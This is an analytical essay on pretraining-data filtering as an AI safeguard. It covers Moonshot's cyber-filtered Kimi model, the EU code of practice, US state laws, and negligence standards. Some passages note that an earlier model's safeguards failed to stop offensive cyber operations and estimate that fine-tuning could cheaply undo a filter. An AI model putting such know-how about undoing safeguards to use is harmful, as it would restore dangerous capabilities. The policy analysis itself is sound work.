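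In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models after testing could not rule out that the models could help someone make biological weapons. According to the November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, the companies reported adding security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

The likely reason is timing. Under a typical framework, a developer tests a model and adds safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, when there is no model to test. A developer could decide to filter because its previous model came close to the threshold, but that requires a forecast, and few frameworks seem to be built around forecasts.

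Frameworks give open-weight developers an indirect reason to filter. Meta's framework, as the Report summarises it, rules out releasing a model that poses a "high" cyber, chemical or biological risk. A filter that keeps a model below that level would let Meta publish the weights. But a developer may filter just enough to pass the test, even if an attacker could easily restore the missing knowledge. OpenAI guarded against this by attacking its gpt-oss model before deciding to release it.

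### Moonshot's cyber filter

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills.

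Moonshot tested the model on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore fell short about twice as often, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model, so the filter slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability without reversing it.

This is close to the matched comparison that research on cyber filtering had lacked, and at a far larger scale than the academic experiments. The result fits the view that hacking depends mostly on general programming skill, which a developer wants to keep. But Moonshot changed the practice exercises as well as the text, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from pretraining data. The unfiltered version also scored near the top of the scale, where tests are poor at measuring differences. AsiaOne's account doesn't mention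 any attempt to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning, which an attacker would obviously try on an open-weight model.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim relies on a version of what the Report calls marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible. By that standard, a filter can succeed even if the model remains very good at hacking. The Report warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over many releases.

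Government testing may have prompted Moonshot's filter. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that UK AISI and its American counterpart published a preliminary assessment of an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 23 July 2026. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot released the weights four days later and announced the filtered model three months after that. The published findings gave Moonshot good reason to try a different kind of safeguard.

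The order of events suggests that the assessment may have influenced Moonshot, but AsiaOne's report does not mention the assessment or the International AI Safety Report. Moonshot also had domestic reasons to filter. The week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have started filtering well before this proposal, though it may have anticipated the policy. For now, the case belongs with those in which a developer adopted filtering without a known citation of these assessments.

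Chinese official guidance on filtering also predates the Report's. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. The Report lists the second version, from 2025, among non-binding guidance. The first version didn't include hacking among its examples, so it doesn't explain what Moonshot did.

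### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties.

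Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in another way. The American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which has published many open-weight models, declined to sign.

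Measure 5.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires signatories to adopt safeguards that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to fine-tune or jailbreak the model. They must also take into account how they release the model. The measure lists eight examples of safeguards, the first of which is filtering and cleaning training data. The examples are joined by "and/or", so a signatory can comply without filtering.

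The code's only example of data to filter is text that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. This choice is surprising because the evidence that filtering works is much better for knowledge, such as information about weapons, than for tendencies.

Summaries of the EU's GPAI Code don't always make clear that filtering is optional. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) correctly says that appropriate mitigations "can include" filtering. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, writes that signatories must implement mitigations and that "such measures include filtering training data", which a client could easily read as an obligation to filter.

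The code's robustness requirement constrains open-weight developers more than its list of examples does. The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a safeguard that fails under fine-tuning is not appropriate, however well it works otherwise. If an open-weight model poses an unacceptable biological risk once its content filters and refusals are removed, its developer has few options besides filtering the training data or keeping the weights private.

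The same requirement could also count against filtering. UK AISI's researchers estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 for someone who already has the relevant papers. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such a filter isn't "sufficiently robust" either, at least for a model with more dangerous abilities than the small models in that experiment.

### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

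The code also uses two general terms that could give a survey of research legal weight. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. According to one of the recitals, which guide how to interpret the code, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art.

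Commitment 1 also requires each signatory to have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, takes this to mean developers must meet and exceed best practices.

Whether filtering is best practice depends on what developers accept, so the relevant evidence is the Report's remark that they are adopting such techniques. The Report's scientific assessments of filtering matter more for deciding whether it is state of the art. The remark about adoption is vaguer than those assessments, but it could have more effect on whether filtering counts as best practice, because a method can become best practice through acceptance even if the tests of it are poor.

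Another recital encourages targeted methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This makes crude filtering harder to defend, although the recital acknowledges that targeted methods take more technical effort. It also calls for regulators to recognise other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A developer could cite the recital to justify a narrow filter or a different method.

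The code appeared on 10 July 2025, a month before *Deep Ignorance* and four months before the Report's first assessment of filtering, so it cannot have drawn on either. The drafters could have known of earlier research or of the American institute's draft guidelines, but the safety chapter cites neither for filtering. The chapter does refer to outside work on matters other than choosing safeguards. It cites a RAND report as an example of guidance on protecting model weights, and it requires signatories to consider information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when they identify risks, if the EU's AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose.

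The code and the Report are connected mainly through people who worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the code's safety chapter, and Daniel Privitera, an adviser on the Report, was a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the Report, chaired another. They may have carried ideas in either direction, which would explain why the two documents resemble each other without a citation.

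### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reduces catastrophic risks and how it approaches the use of "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require developers to filter pretraining data.

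The Report does not fit well into any of the three categories. A national or international standard normally comes from a standards body, such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization, through a formal process. The Report seems closer to "industry-consensus best practices", but a developer could cite its statement that best practices are "not yet established" to argue that no consensus exists.

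The law's preamble credits a different group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Two lead writers of that group's report, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also belong to the International AI Safety Report's writing group. Legislators can evidently use a synthesis of research, but California's legislators cited one that the state's governor had commissioned to inform policy.

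SB 53 could still affect filtering, because a developer that commits to filtering in its framework has to do it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a careless claim about filtered data could violate it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Illinois law is similar. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could probably meet these requirements without filtering pretraining data, unless its framework promised to do so.

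The table classifies the main cases.

| Filter or rule | Date | Subject | Link to the Report and the institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss | 2024 and 2025 | Weapons, among others | Practice came first, and the Report later recorded gpt-oss |
| Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 | 2024 and 2025 | Harmful websites, abuse material, personal data | Practice came before UK AISI's advice |
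| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Hacking | Same practice, no known citation |
| China's governance framework | September 2024 | Weapons | Same practice, before the Report assessed it |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Left to the developer | Same practice as an optional example, no citation |
| California's SB 53 | In force 2026 | Filtering not named | No direct link |

### Do the assessments set a standard of care?

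A standard of care is the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable person or company. If someone used an unfiltered open-weight model to make a weapon, the victims might argue that a reasonable developer would have filtered its pretraining data. Courts have hardly begun to decide such questions about AI, but older cases show how the argument could go.

In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer that doesn't filter its pretraining data could not excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors don't either.

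The Report would help show that the developer knew about the precaution. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on the 2026 edition, which describes filtering as a way to make open-weight models harder to misuse, so these companies could hardly claim to be unaware of it. The argument is weaker against Moonshot because no Chinese AI developer was among the industry reviewers, although China nominated a member of the advisory panel.

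Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, which for filtering would look like this:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

A developer who doesn't filter is negligent if *B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*, where *B* is the burden of filtering, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities of a disaster without and with filtering, and *L* is the size of the loss. For biological weapons, *L* could be enormous, and the computing part of *B* was under 1% of the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, so even a small reduction in probability might be enough to make a failure to filter negligent.

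This argument is serious, but it leaves out part of the burden *B*, the loss to vaccine researchers and students who need the biology that filtering removes. Hardly anyone has measured that loss. The Report also doesn't estimate *P*₀ or *P*₁, and its "10 times" figure can't substitute for either probability.

A developer's lawyers would probably start by pointing out that the Report makes no recommendations. It would be odd for a court to treat its summary of the science as a set of rules, and perhaps unfair to the experts who agreed to take part on the basis that it would recommend nothing.

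Even with the disclaimer, a court can use a scientific survey like the Report as evidence of what people knew, much as it might use a medical review that recommends no treatment. UK AISI's post is closer to advice, since its researchers singled out data curation for open-weight models. The Report's statement that best practices are not yet established is a better defence than its disclaimer. That statement is direct evidence against calling filtering "best practice", but weaker evidence against calling it "state of the art", because the EU's definition of that term goes beyond what developers have settled on.

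Nobody has defined adequate filtering. One developer removed more than 8% of documents with a word list, another cut several biology datasets in half, and a third used filtering that lowered a hacking score from 90.5% to 81.0%. All three could truthfully say that they filtered. Neither the Report nor the institutes specify which subjects to remove, how many dangerous documents a filter may miss, or how long the resulting model must withstand an attack. A filtering requirement that specified none of these would mostly reward companies for announcing that they had filtered.

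Regulators could avoid this by judging the finished model and letting the developer choose the method. The EU code already tends towards this approach. Signatories have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable and test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning, with more thorough tests when the decision to release depends on those safeguards. This is better than requiring developers to remove a set percentage of documents, because it would expose a filter that looks strict but achieves little. It also makes the Report less important, because a developer would have to pass a demanding test whether or not the Report is favourable about filtering.

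Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers have limited access to information on how developers test models and how well safeguards work. Their November update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls led to real-world results. A court or regulator checking a developer's claims about filtering would often have to rely on the developer's own account of what the filter removed.

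The EU code helps with this more than SB 53 does. Signatories must give the AI Office a report that covers every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are. They must also keep a detailed description of the mitigations for at least ten years and provide it on request. Model evaluation teams, including outside evaluators, should receive "relevant training data" where appropriate. The public gets much less, because companies may publish a summary and remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets.

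Checking a description of a filter against the filtered dataset takes skilled people, however. In a statement published with the code, the chairs of the safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and urged the Commission to recruit experts the way UK AISI does. They also suggested reviewing the code about every two years, which would let the drafters specify what a good filter has to achieve.
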